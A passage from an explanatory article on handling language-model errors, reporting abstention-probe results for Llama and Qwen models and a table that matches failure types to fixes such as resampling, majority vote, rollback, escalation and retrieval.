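| Without the probe | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| With the probe | 10 | 10 | 81 |

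By abstaining, the system avoided about 45 wrong answers and lost about 12 right ones. If an abstention counts as zero, this is a net benefit when a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. Half of the remaining answers were still wrong. For Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy on attempted questions rose only from 5.5% to 11.3%. Obeso and colleagues consider the method impractical for now because it loses so many right answers.

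A person could review the withheld answers instead. For Llama-3.3-70B, the reviewer would have to check 57 extra answers per 100 questions, and about 80% of them would be wrong. Whether this is better than a retry depends on the reviewer's time and error rate, which the experiment didn't measure. The probe needs access to the model's activations, so users of most hosted models would have to rely on another signal.

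### Matching the fix to the failure

The measurements below come from different models and tasks, so comparing their sizes doesn't show which fix works better. The first column describes when the case for each fix is strongest.

| Kind of failure | Fix to try | What it needs | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance slip that a test can catch | One or two blind resamples | A reliable check and varied sampling | About half of the gain from eight retries came in the first two (Verma) |
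| Varied errors, with the right answer still the most common | Majority vote | Comparable answers and many samples | 64 samples raised GPQA accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but hurt 56.6% of questions (Bahuguna) |
| Low confidence, with no test available | Retry, then select among the attempts | Informative confidence ratings and a good selector | Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9% at 2.7 times the cost (Cao and colleagues) |
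| Slip partway through a long calculation | A reasoning model | More tokens per answer | 40.8% of faulty traces recovered, against 17.8% for ordinary models (Nyandwi and colleagues) |
| Local error in a mostly sound program | Rollback | Tests on partial code and control of decoding | 41.5% solved, against 23.2% for a weak restart control (Wu, Li and colleagues) |
| Repeated failure by a cheap model | Escalation | A model with different strengths | After one failure, 43.6% success against 14.3% for a retry (Cui and colleagues) |
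| Failed reasoning carried into the next prompt | A clean prompt | Nothing extra | 17 of 23 right, against 9 of 23 with the failed reasoning (Fu and colleagues) |
| Wrong fact that a database contains | Retry with the correct value | A reference source | 80% to 97% of flagged errors repaired, as Polat and colleagues found |
| Missing knowledge, with no source to consult | Abstention or human review | A detector, and a user who can accept no answer | Wrong answers fell from 55 to 10 per 100 questions, and right ones from 21 to 10 (Obeso and colleagues) |
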